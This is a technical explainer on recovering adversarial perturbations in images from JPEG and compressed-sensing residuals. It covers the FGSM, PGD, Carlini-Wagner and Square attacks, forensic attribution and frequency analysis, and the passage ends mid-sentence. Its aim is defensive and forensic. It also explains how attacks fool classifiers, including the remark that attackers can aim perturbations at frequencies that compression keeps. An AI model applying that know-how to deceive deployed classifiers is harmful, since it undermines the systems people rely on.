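# Estimating adversarial perturbations from image reconstruction residuals without knowing the attack

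## Adversarial perturbations and the problem of recovering them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker adds to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. The change is typically too faint for a person to notice. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes the image's pixel values and gives a score to each label it has learned. Someone studying the attack afterwards usually has only the altered image, without the original or the software used to alter it.

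It is sometimes possible to estimate the perturbation anyway. JPEG compression, denoising and compressed sensing (which rebuilds a signal from few samples by assuming that a few numbers can describe it) all tend to lose small, irregular detail. If they lose the perturbation too, subtracting the rebuilt image from the attacked one leaves an approximation of it. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, took up this approach after noticing that the subtraction can leave a clearly visible mark. They call the difference a fingerprint, but the more general term is residual.

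The best-known adversarial example is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the GoogLeNet network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Write x for the clean photograph and δ for the pattern, which is the perturbation. The attacked image, or adversarial example, is then

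x' = x + δ

and GoogLeNet is the victim model, the classifier that the attacker set out to fool.

This δ was about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. According to a caption in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the change applied to 32-bit numbers and was too small to alter the 8-bit version. Saving the panda as an ordinary image file would therefore have erased the perturbation, leaving nothing to recover. Most of the experiments on recovery use larger changes.

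Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes work with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights of size 0.01 and shifts of 8/255, the total moves by about 47. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the total by about 0.12. So a perturbation can look like noise but have a much larger effect, and an estimate with the right sizes but the wrong signs would not reproduce that effect.

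### Measuring a perturbation

Attackers usually work within a budget, ε, the largest perturbation they allow themselves. The budget means nothing until someone says how to measure size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual measures, which are all norms (ways of turning a list of numbers into one length):

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed.
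- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, however many pixels changed.

If the four pixels of a grey image change by 0, 8, −8 and 4 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation has an ℓ0 size of 3, an ℓ2 size of 12/255 and an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. A very common ℓ∞ budget, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 levels. In a colour image, this limit applies to the red, green and blue values separately.

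ℓ2 budgets are harder to read because they depend on the size of the image. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, an ℓ2 budget of 1 comes to about two thirds of a grey level per value. Over a 32-by-32 image, the size in the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, the same budget comes to about 4.6 grey levels. None of these norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner themselves point out.

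### The attacks

An attacker with a copy of the victim model can use its gradient. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on image x when the correct label is y. The gradient of J with respect to x shows, for every pixel value, which direction of change would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced alongside the panda, uses this once:

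δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Nearly every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. Software then clips the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, so the change can be smaller in very dark or very bright areas.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, bringing the image back within the budget after each one. It often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard benchmark. Nicholson and Emanuele ran it for 250 steps, each a hundredth of ε, so at ε = 8/255 a single step changes a value by 0.08 of a grey level. The final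 changes can be anywhere between −ε and ε, whereas FGSM's are either −ε or ε.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) has no fixed budget in its usual ℓ2 form. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that stops falling once the wrong label is ahead by a chosen margin. The size therefore varies from image to image. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 0.33 on CIFAR-10 with its default weight. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that also looks for a small change. It treats the boundary between two labels as flat, steps straight towards it, and repeats until the label flips. The perturbation is the sum of these steps.

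FGSM, PGD, CW and DeepFool are white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals. Square, from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a black-box attack that uses only the scores the model returns. It tries square-shaped changes at random positions, without using gradients. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), combines two versions of PGD with Square and another attack called FAB, with all settings fixed in advance. An image produced by AutoAttack may therefore carry a PGD-like perturbation or a pattern of squares, depending on which attack succeeded.

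Adversarial patches also fit the equation x' = x + δ, but δ is large inside the patch and zero outside it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a conspicuous printed sticker; with it on a table, a classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Some researchers use the word "patch" more loosely. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, kept their patches within an ℓ∞ budget, so a good result on "patches" can refer to either a conspicuous sticker or a small square of faint noise.

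### The estimation problem

An investigator has the attacked image x' and wants to recover the perturbation δ. The equation x' = x + δ has two unknowns, the clean image x and δ, so it does not determine δ on its own. With 8-bit images and ε = 8/255, each value in the clean image could be any of up to 17 grey levels, and every combination of these levels fits x' equally well. To choose among them, the investigator has to assume something about what clean images look like or what attacks do.

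Reconstruction methods start from clean images. They return a picture x̂ that is supposed to resemble x, and the estimate is

δ̂ = x' − x̂

Any error in the reconstruction x̂ carries over in full to the estimated perturbation δ̂. This is a serious problem because the perturbation is much weaker than the image. A perturbation of 8 grey levels is about 3% of the full range, so a reconstruction that is off by 3% of the range produces errors as large as the perturbation.

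Knowing the attack would not be enough to recover the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times from random points around the same image. The perturbed images had very similar losses but lay far apart, in directions close to 90° from one another. An investigator who knew that the attack was PGD and had a copy of the victim model could run it again and get an effective perturbation that has little in common with the one in the image.

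People often confuse this problem with three others. One is detection, which means determining only whether someone has attacked an image. The detector in *ForensicsSAM* (2025) is a small network that gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be adversarial. Such a detector can be right about every image without providing any information about δ. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) consider detection easier because a rough measure of how far an image is from normal can be enough. They suggest running a detector first, then estimating the perturbation in the images it flags.

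Defence here means restoring the correct label. A reconstruction can do that and still give a poor residual. For example, blurring away half of the perturbation may be enough to change the label from "gibbon" back to "panda", but the blur also removes detail from the fur and leaves, and that detail ends up in the residual. A reconstruction with low pixel error can also fail to restore the label. In Gong and colleagues' main test, the denoiser with the smallest pixel error restored the fewest labels.

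The remaining related problem is attribution, which means identifying the algorithm, the settings or the source behind an attacked image. A residual may help, and Nicholson and Emanuele trained a classifier to identify attacks from residuals, but δ̂ does not itself identify the attack. Attribution also varies in difficulty. Yao and colleagues tried to infer features of the victim model, such as its architecture, from adversarial examples. Identifying the attacker is harder still. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by their knowledge of the model, the changes they can make and their goal. For linear models, they proved that if any two of these are fixed, some choice of the third makes the observed attack optimal. Their investigator has the clean inputs and so knows δ exactly, which means that even a perfect estimate of the perturbation would leave many possible attackers.

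### Why recover the perturbation at all

The practical reasons for recovering a perturbation are mostly forensic. Gong and colleagues describe the aim as diagnosing an attack after it has happened, including which parts of the image the attacker relied on. Nicholson and Emanuele note that defences have a poor record. They argue that if classifiers will stay vulnerable for the foreseeable future, the prospect of attribution might at least deter some attackers. They hope for this effect but have not shown it, and it depends on attribution revealing much more than the name of an algorithm that anyone can download.

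DARPA, the US military's research agency, made a broader version of the argument and funded some of the research. Its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme opened for proposals in July 2020. The official notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020), covers falsified images, video, audio and text as well as attacks on machine learning. DARPA wanted automatic ways to recover the "toolchain" behind each attack, meaning the tools and processes used to create it. The first phase was to produce algorithms for this, and the second was to build searchable databases of toolchains.

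Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reported DARPA's reasoning that an attacker's tools reveal something about the attacker. A slightly modified public tool points to someone with enough skill to modify it. A perturbation unlike any on record may point to a highly skilled, well-resourced attacker. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a capable attacker can also use a public tool, and DARPA expected some toolchains to include steps that hide the deception.

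Gong and colleagues credit the RED programme with supporting their work, and Nicholson and Emanuele also had DARPA funding. The programme's name became a label for the research area. In an early example, *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), Goebel, Bunk and colleagues identified attack settings from pixel statistics and from the residuals of a Laplacian filter, which measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours. By 2024 there was enough material for a monograph, Yao, Guo and colleagues' *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*, about half of which is on computer-generated images.

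### Three meanings of "without knowing the attack"

DARPA's long-term goals included methods that need little or no prior knowledge of particular toolchains. Researchers often call these methods attack-agnostic. The term covers at least three setups, which support quite different claims.

The strictest way to work without knowing the attack is to use a fixed reconstruction that requires no attack data. JPEG compression applies the same procedure to every image, whether it was perturbed by PGD, by Square, or not at all. Compressed sensing with a standard set of image patterns is fixed in the same way. Someone still has to choose the settings, though, and picking the JPEG quality level that works best on known attacks would introduce some knowledge of those attacks.

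Other researchers train a reconstruction network on some attacks and test it on others. Gong and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of clean and attacked images from FGSM, PGD and CW, then tested it on AutoAttack and on Feature Attack, which makes an image resemble a different one in the attacked classifier's internal layers. AutoAttack is only partly unseen, because it relies mainly on improved versions of PGD, so Feature Attack is the more demanding test. Success on either does not guarantee success on other attacks.

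Nicholson and Emanuele's system computes the residual with a JPEG or compressed-sensing step that uses no information about the attack, but the network that classifies the residual was trained on labelled examples from 17 classes. Each class is a particular attack and, where the attack has a budget, a particular ε. The network will therefore assign an image from any other attack to one of these 17 classes. Nicholson and Emanuele left unknown attacks to future work.

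Souri and colleagues' method also subtracts a reconstruction from the attacked image, but they trained the reconstruction network together with the attack classifier and used the classifier's errors to update the reconstruction network. Their residual therefore depends partly on the attack labels and is not attack-agnostic, even though the network needs only the attacked image after training.

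## What a residual contains: a calculation with JPEG

A residual always consists of the true perturbation plus whatever the reconstruction got wrong. Substituting x' = x + δ into its definition gives

δ̂ = x' − x̂ = δ + (x − x̂)

Subtracting δ from both sides gives δ̂ − δ = x − x̂. The error in the estimated perturbation is therefore the same, pixel by pixel, as the error in the reconstructed image. This holds for any attack and any reconstruction method, including JPEG and trained networks.

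It also gives a quick way to judge whether a reconstruction is good enough. Engineers usually rate reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the root-mean-square error with the full range of 255 grey levels on a logarithmic scale. A PSNR of 30 decibels means an error of about 8 levels. If an attack moved every pixel by 8 levels, guessing that there was no perturbation would give the same error. At 36 decibels the error is about 4 levels and at 40 decibels about 2.5, which is still far too large for estimating an attack with ε = 1/255.

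These are averages over the whole image. A reconstruction can be nearly perfect in a clear sky and poor along the branches of a tree, and the estimated perturbation will then be good only in the sky.

### Image leakage

Some reconstruction methods are linear, meaning that every output pixel is a fixed weighted sum of input pixels. A simple blur is an example. Write such a method as a matrix R, so that x̂ = Rx', and write I for the matrix that leaves an image unchanged. Then

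δ̂ = (I − R)x' = (I − R)δ + (I − R)x

The term (I − R)δ is the part of the perturbation that R removes, and (I − R)x is image leakage, the detail of the clean image that R removes along with it.

Suppose two pixels have clean values of 100 and 110, and the reconstruction replaces both with their average. If the attacker adds 8 to the first and subtracts 8 from the second, the attacked values are 108 and 102, and their average is 105. The residual is (3, −3), which is the whole perturbation, (8, −8), plus leakage of (−5, 5) from the image's own detail. If the attacker instead adds 8 to both pixels, the average rises to 113 and the residual is (−5, 5). The reconstruction then contains the whole perturbation, and the residual contains only the image's own detail.

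A perfect estimate would need Rx = x and Rδ = 0. But R acts on the attacked image as a whole, so if it keeps a pattern in the photograph, it also keeps that pattern in the perturbation. A stronger blur removes more of both the photograph and the perturbation. At the extremes, R changes nothing and the residual is zero, or R returns a blank image and the residual is the attacked image.

Halving the perturbation δ halves its contribution to the residual, (I − R)δ, but leaves the leakage from the image, (I − R)x, unchanged. Weaker attacks are therefore harder to recover, even when the reconstruction is just as good.

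### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG is not quite linear, because it rounds. The identity δ̂ = δ + (x − x̂) still holds exactly, and the rounding is simple enough to follow by hand. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed and Resized JPEG Images* (2018) sets out the encoding steps:

1. The encoder converts each pixel from red, green and blue to one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. It usually stores the colour channels at a lower resolution.
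2. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value.
3. It applies a cosine transform to each block. This turns the 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides every coefficient by a step, q, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Each of the 64 positions has its own step.
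5. It packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss.

To display the image, a decoder multiplies each whole number by its step and reverses the transform and the colour conversion. Apart from the reduced colour resolution and minor rounding of the final pixel values, all the loss comes from the rounding in step 4.

The cosine transform itself loses no information. With the usual scaling, the squares of the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 64 pixel values. The coefficient for the flat tone is one eighth of the sum of the pixel values, so raising every pixel in the block by one grey level raises that coefficient by 8.

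### One coefficient at a time

Call the clean image's coefficient c and the perturbation's coefficient d. The transform is linear, so the attacked image has the coefficient c + d. JPEG rebuilds this as q × round((c + d)/q), and the residual gets the remainder:

r = c + d − q × round((c + d)/q)

The following values are illustrations, all with a step of 10.

| Clean coefficient c | Perturbation d | JPEG rebuilds | Residual r | Result |
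| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | exact |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | −3 | wrong sign |
| 23 | 0 | 20 | 3 | leakage only |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 2 | mostly kept in the reconstruction |

A perturbation of 4 on its own is less than half a step, so JPEG rounds it to zero and the residual equals the perturbation. If the clean coefficient is 3, the total is 7, which JPEG rounds up to 10. The residual is then −3, which has the opposite sign from the perturbation. The clean coefficient of 23 leaves a residual of 3 even without an attack. JPEG rounds a perturbation of 12 to 10, so most of the attack remains in the compressed image and the residual is only 2.

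The second case also shows why the linear formula is only a guide here. Coefficients of 3 and 4 separately leave residuals of 3 and 4, but their sum, 7, leaves a residual of −3.

A residual coefficient can never be larger than half a step. It equals the perturbation's coefficient only if c is an exact multiple of q and d is no more than half a step. In photographs the multiple is usually zero, because most fine patterns are weak or absent in any given block. The other common case is a clean picture that came from a JPEG file with the same steps and block boundaries. Nearly all its coefficients are already close to multiples of q, so leakage almost disappears. Resizing or cropping the picture to fit a classifier usually moves the coefficients away from those multiples.

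If a large clean coefficient c is equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples of q, then so is c + d, whatever the value of d. The residual coefficient then contains no information about the perturbation. It is noise with a root-mean-square size of q/√12, or about 2.9 for a step of 10.

### A sign perturbation at quality 75

Suppose the attack moves every pixel of a grey image up or down by 8 levels, as FGSM does at ε = 8/255, and assume for illustration that the signs are random. The squares of the 64 changes in a block add up to 64 × 64. The cosine transform preserves that total and, with random signs, spreads it evenly on average among the 64 coefficients, so each coefficient of the perturbation has a root-mean-square size of 8.

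The step determines whether a coefficient of 8 ends up in the residual. The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC, 1993) includes a table of steps for brightness, based on the weakest patterns that people can see. The steps for fine patterns are large because people are poor at judging the exact strength of those patterns. The table is only an example, and software may use others, so "quality 75" has a definite meaning only for a particular encoder.

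Most encoders follow the convention in Debian's *jcparam.c*, a source file from the libjpeg library. Quality 50 uses the standard table as it is, and quality 75 halves the steps. According to a comment in FFmpeg's *jpegquanttables.c*, the standard describes the quality with halved steps as "very good".

*Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) gives the full table and the rounding formula. The brightness steps calculated from these at quality 75 range from 5 to 61. Along the diagonal of the block, from the flat tone to the finest checkerboard, the steps are 8, 6, 8, 15, 34, 52, 60 and 50.

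For the finest pattern, half a step is 25, about three times the typical perturbation coefficient. In a smooth part of the photograph, the clean coefficient for this pattern is near zero, so JPEG rounds the sum of the two coefficients to zero and the residual keeps nearly all of the perturbation at that frequency. For the flat tone, half a step is only 4. The perturbation's coefficient alone would exceed that about 53% of the time, and the clean coefficient is often in the hundreds. The reconstruction therefore closely matches the attacked image's brightness, and the small remainder in the residual contains almost no information about δ.

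In the full table, 43 of the 64 positions have a half-step larger than 8. If the perturbation's signs are random, these positions hold about two thirds of its energy (the sum of its squares). This fraction is a rough guide to how much of the perturbation can reach the residual more or less intact in smooth areas. The fraction is lower in textured areas because the clean coefficients are larger there.

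The assumption of random signs matters a great deal. If the attack raises all 64 pixels in a block by 8 levels, the perturbation has one non-zero coefficient, 64. This is exactly eight quantization steps of 8, so JPEG keeps all of it and the residual is the same as without the attack.

### What quality 25 changes

Quality 25 doubles the standard steps to a range of 20 to 242, roughly four times as coarse as at quality 75. Even the smallest half-step, 10, is larger than the perturbation's typical coefficient of 8, so in an otherwise blank block most of the perturbation would end up in the residual at every frequency.

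Photographs are rarely blank, however. In the next table, which is again an illustration, the perturbation's coefficient is 9 in every row, so a perfect residual would be 9 throughout.

| Pattern | Clean coefficient | Residual at quality 75 (step) | Residual at quality 25 (step) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat tone | 205 | −2 (8) | −10 (32) |
| Medium detail, smooth area | 1 | −2 (12) | 10 (48) |
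| Medium detail, textured area | 14 | −1 (12) | 23 (48) |
| Finest detail | 2 | 11 (50) | 11 (198) |

The residual already contains the finest detail at quality 75, so lowering the quality to 25 adds nothing there. It helps with medium detail in smooth areas, where the residual goes from −2 to 10. In a textured area, the residual then contains the whole perturbation, but also 14 units of the photograph. For the flat tone, quality 25 only increases the noise, from about 2.3 to 9.2 by the q/√12 rule.

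Lowering the JPEG quality recovers more of the perturbation but also leaks more of the image into the residual, and the best setting depends on the picture. Nicholson and Emanuele tried qualities of 75 and 25, and their networks were about equally accurate at identifying the attack with either. The investigator does the compressing and can choose any setting, including qualities below 50, which are extremely rare in saved files according to *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018).

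### Why a pattern becomes visible

The visible mark that prompted Nicholson and Emanuele's work can appear in a residual even though the attacked image looks normal. This is partly because the attacked image has edges and textures that vary by 100 levels or more, which make a change of 8 levels hard to notice. Subtracting the reconstruction removes most of those edges and textures.

A residual contains small positive and negative numbers, which a screen cannot show directly. A common way to display them is to multiply by some factor and add 128, so that zero appears as mid-grey. With a factor of 10, a change of +8 becomes 208 and a change of −8 becomes 48. This amplification stretches a range of 16 levels over most of the scale, which makes the perturbation easy to see without making the perturbation itself any larger.

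Amplifying a JPEG residual also amplifies leakage. Outlines of the photographed object can show up strongly, and so can a grid of 8-by-8 blocks, because JPEG rounds each block separately. Neither comes from the attacker. Before interpreting a visible mark, it makes sense to compress some unattacked photographs at the same setting and amplify their residuals by the same factor for comparison.

JPEG also changes how some perturbations look. The Square attack adds flat squares, and JPEG mostly keeps the flat tone inside a large one. Where the square's border cuts through a block, it produces some fine ripples that are weak enough for JPEG to round away. By this calculation, the residual of a large flat square would look more like its outline than the square itself.

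### Where perturbations put their energy

The calculation so far has assumed that the perturbation is spread evenly over all frequencies. Measurements give some support, but not as a general rule, to the popular account that JPEG compression removes the attack and leaves the picture. This account is more favourable to JPEG because it holds that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency noise, and JPEG's steps are coarsest at high frequencies.

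In practice, JPEG does remove a larger share of the energy at high frequencies. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested four face photographs at quality 50 and reported that at least 95% of the energy in the flat-tone and low-frequency coefficients survived compression, compared with 56.5% at high frequencies. Four photographs are too few to settle the exact shares, but compression was far from stripping out the high frequencies, even at a harsher setting than 75.

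The frequency of the perturbations themselves is harder to determine. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) call the view that they are high-frequency a misconception. They computed how strongly a perturbation at each frequency affects a model's output under a PGD attack, averaged over the validation images of three datasets. Ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10's small images were sensitive mainly to high frequencies, while those trained on ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet were sensitive to low to middle frequencies.

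Maiya and colleagues then confined attacks to one frequency at a time. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, high-frequency attacks worked best. After adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, low-frequency attacks worked better. The ImageNet and TinyImageNet models did not show this reversal. Maiya and colleagues argue that early successes with blurring and JPEG, mostly on CIFAR-10, led researchers to assume that all perturbations were high-frequency. A JPEG residual that works well on CIFAR-10 may therefore miss more of the perturbation on larger photographs.

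A more recent measurement on ImageNet models seems to show the opposite. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) made PGD perturbations with ε = 4/255 and added up their power at each frequency. The power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the high ones. Other budgets, an ℓ2 version of PGD, and FGSM gave very similar profiles.

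The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Shao and colleagues summed the power over rings in the frequency plane, and a ring at a high frequency contains many more coefficients than one at a low frequency. Their highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles across the image, contains three quarters of the coefficients up to 112 cycles, so it would have three quarters of the power in that range even if the noise were spread evenly. A rising curve therefore does not show that individual high-frequency coefficients are stronger, and JPEG's rounding depends on the strength of individual coefficients.

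Maiya and colleagues measured sensitivity, not the finished perturbation. The two can differ because FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the sign of each gradient value. They point out that this moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. The sign step cannot be the whole explanation, since Shao and colleagues found much the same profile for ℓ2 PGD, which does not need it.

These frequencies correspond to positions in a JPEG block's coefficient table. In an image 224 pixels wide, each position along the edge of the table adds about 14 cycles across the image. The band from 28 to 56 cycles, which Shao and colleagues also examined, covers positions where the quantization steps at quality 75 are only 5 to 12. A perturbation coefficient of 8 in that band will often stay in the reconstruction, even though 56 cycles across a picture looks like fairly fine detail.

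The frequencies in a perturbation also depend on the victim model. Shao and colleagues tested networks whose training encouraged them to match recordings from the human visual cortex. Perturbations made against these networks had less of their power in the 56-to-112 band than those made against an ordinary network. When the recordings came from higher visual areas, the perturbations also had more of their power in the 28-to-56 band and below 3.5 cycles. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise found that perturbations depend on both the dataset and the model, and that those made against a model biased towards low frequencies are lower in frequency. The same attack software can therefore leave more or less of its perturbation in a JPEG residual depending on which classifier it targeted, which the investigator may not know.

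*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets, which split an image into bands by both scale and location. Across three datasets, four models and two attacks (FGSM and PGD), clean and attacked images had the lowest cosine similarity in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands. Cosine similarity falls when the perturbation is strong relative to the image in the same band. For a residual, it is arguably a more useful measure than raw power, because leakage also depends on the image. No wavelet in the study separated the perturbation completely, and splitting the bands further did not help, so no choice among these bands gave both Rx = x and Rδ = 0 in the linear formula.

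An attacker can also choose the perturbation's frequencies, and one who expects JPEG can aim for those it preserves. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD at ε = 8/255 on models that answer questions about images, with the perturbation restricted to either low or high frequencies. Over 400 samples, the two versions differed by at most four percentage points on both measures of success, so fooling such a model does not require high-frequency noise.

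Some attacks produce mostly low-frequency perturbations because of how they work. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters the compact code that an image generator uses to represent an image, and the generator then turns that code back into pixels. The resulting perturbation was concentrated near zero frequency, while attacks that adjusted pixels directly spread their energy to much higher frequencies. JPEG at quality 75 would keep most of such a low-frequency perturbation, so the residual would be mostly leakage.

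Conspicuous patches are also hard to estimate from a residual. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) used a five-level wavelet transform to compare adversarial patches and printed textures with ordinary pieces of photographs, and found that the adversarial ones were stronger at every level. Their coefficients can easily exceed half a quantization step, so JPEG will retain much of the patch. The fine detail left in the residual might still show where the patch is, without giving a usable estimate of what the attacker put there.

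Some indirect evidence suggests that the part of a perturbation that JPEG keeps can still mislead a network. In *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that mark the edited regions of a photograph. JPEG compression barely helped against FGSM at any strength they tried, and helped moderately against the Carlini-Wagner attack. This result is consistent with the calculation but doesn't confirm it, because they did not measure which frequencies survived, and compression may also have erased some of the traces of editing that these networks use.

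### Brightness and colour

JPEG treats brightness and colour differently, so it matters how a perturbation divides between them. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) measured this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with the attacks FGSM, PGD and DDN. The red, green and blue channels had nearly equal shares of the perturbation, but after conversion to JPEG's colour space, the brightness channel (Y) had clearly more than either colour channel (Cb and Cr). For FGSM at the largest budget against a ResNet50 network, the average ℓ2 distances were 8.60 for Y, 5.20 for Cb and 5.10 for Cr.

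The conversion alone does not produce this imbalance. It computes Y as 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and Cb and Cr are similar weighted sums. If an attack changed red, green and blue by 8 levels each with independent random signs, the root-mean-square changes would be about 5.3 in Y, 5.0 in Cb and 5.3 in Cr. If all three changed in the same direction, Y would change by 8 and Cb and Cr would not change. A larger change in Y than in Cb and Cr therefore suggests that the attack tends to brighten or darken the whole pixel.

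*Perception Matters* (2020) found the same tendency in 5,000 computer-generated faces. FGSM's signs for the three channels were correlated, and the changes clustered around ±5.5 in Y and around zero in Cb and Cr.

The exact ratios in Pestana and colleagues' results may be unreliable. Against a DenseNet121 network, quadrupling FGSM's budget roughly quadrupled the distances in red, green and blue, as expected, but raised the distance in Y only from 6.40 to 8.10. Colour conversion is linear, so the distance in Y should have quadrupled too, and something else must have affected those figures. The ordering is more reliable, because they report that the distance in Y was significantly higher in all 5,000 images.

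This makes the residual somewhat less useful, because JPEG discards the most information from the colour channels. In the standard colour table, 51 of the 64 quantisation steps are 99, which become 50 at quality 75, and encoders usually halve the colour resolution beforehand. Nearly all of a faint colour perturbation would therefore end up in the residual, along with the photograph's own fine colour detail. But when red, green and blue change together, there is hardly any colour perturbation to recover, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the brightness steps, which are coarse only at high frequencies.

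## How compressed sensing and classical denoising produce residuals

JPEG's quantization steps are based on human vision, so they are coarse only for fine patterns. Compressed sensing has no quantization table. Instead, it takes a random sample of the attacked image's pixels and fits a sparse image to them, meaning one that a few non-zero numbers can describe. If the photograph is sparse and the perturbation is not, the fitted image should resemble the clean photograph.

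Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, present compressed sensing as a way to recover signals when measurements are slow or expensive, as they can be in medical imaging, radar and astronomy. Someone studying an attacked image already has every pixel, but discards some on purpose so that whatever the attacker did to those pixels can't influence the reconstruction.

### Fitting a sparse picture to a sample of pixels

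Nicholson and Emanuele start with an attacked image x' of n pixels and keep k of them at random, where the fraction k/n is a setting. The kept values form a vector b = Sx'. Each row of the sampling matrix S has a single 1, which picks out one pixel.

Another matrix, D, is the dictionary. Its columns are standard patterns, such as the waves of a cosine transform, and a list of coefficients, χ, gives the strength of each pattern, so Dχ is an image. The reconstruction uses the coefficients that minimise

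½‖b − SDχ‖₂² + λ‖χ‖₁

The first term, the data misfit, compares Dχ with the attacked image at the kept pixels only. The second is the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients (the sum of their absolute values) multiplied by λ, a number the investigator chooses. A larger λ gives a simpler image that fits the kept pixels less closely.

The ℓ1 norm replaces a count of the non-zero coefficients, which would measure simplicity more directly. Chou and colleagues explain that finding the solution with the fewest non-zero coefficients is NP-hard in general, because an algorithm may have to try every possible choice of patterns. Using the ℓ1 norm makes the problem manageable and still favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. Every unit of a coefficient's size adds λ to the penalty, however small the coefficient is, so a pattern that barely improves the fit gets a coefficient of exactly zero. A squared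 penalty would add almost nothing for tiny coefficients, so the solution would contain many of them.

The random sampling also matters. If an investigator kept every second pixel of a row, a flat tone and a pattern alternating between light and dark could look identical at the kept pixels, and no algorithm could tell which was in the photograph. Random gaps rarely hide a pattern this way. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) notes that real photographs are only approximately sparse in frequency. The fit sets many weak coefficients to zero, and these end up in the residual as image leakage.

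### The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm

For the minimisation, Nicholson and Emanuele refer to Tao, Boley and Zhang (2015), in *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem*. ISTA, the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, repeats one update. With A = SD, it is

χ_new = shrink(χ + (1/L) Aᵀ(b − Aχ), λ/L)

Here Aᵀ is the transpose of A, and L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The shrink operation moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/L and stops at zero. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a more general version with step size ν and threshold λν.

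If D is orthonormal, so that the transform preserves lengths as JPEG's cosine transform does, and S only selects pixels, then L = 1. Each pass of the algorithm then has a simple meaning in terms of pixels:

1. Turn the current coefficients into a picture. If they all start at zero, the first picture is black.
2. Replace the sampled pixels in this picture with their values from the attacked image, and leave the other pixels alone.
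3. Take the cosine transform of the result.
4. Move every coefficient towards zero by λ, setting those smaller than λ to zero.

The passes continue until the coefficients stop changing, which can take a while. For example, suppose a strip has four pixels, all with the value 100, and the sample omits the second pixel. With λ = 10, the first pass fills the gap with about 9, and the second pass raises that to about 18. The value eventually settles at 93.3, below 100 because the penalty lowers the brightness of the whole strip.

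Stopping the reconstruction early adds avoidable error to the residual. According to Tao and colleagues, the bound on ISTA's error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k iterations. FISTA, an accelerated version that extrapolates from the last two results, improves this to 1/k². FISTA can be slower close to the solution, so they suggest switching back to ISTA towards the end.

Once the coefficients have settled, the last two steps are

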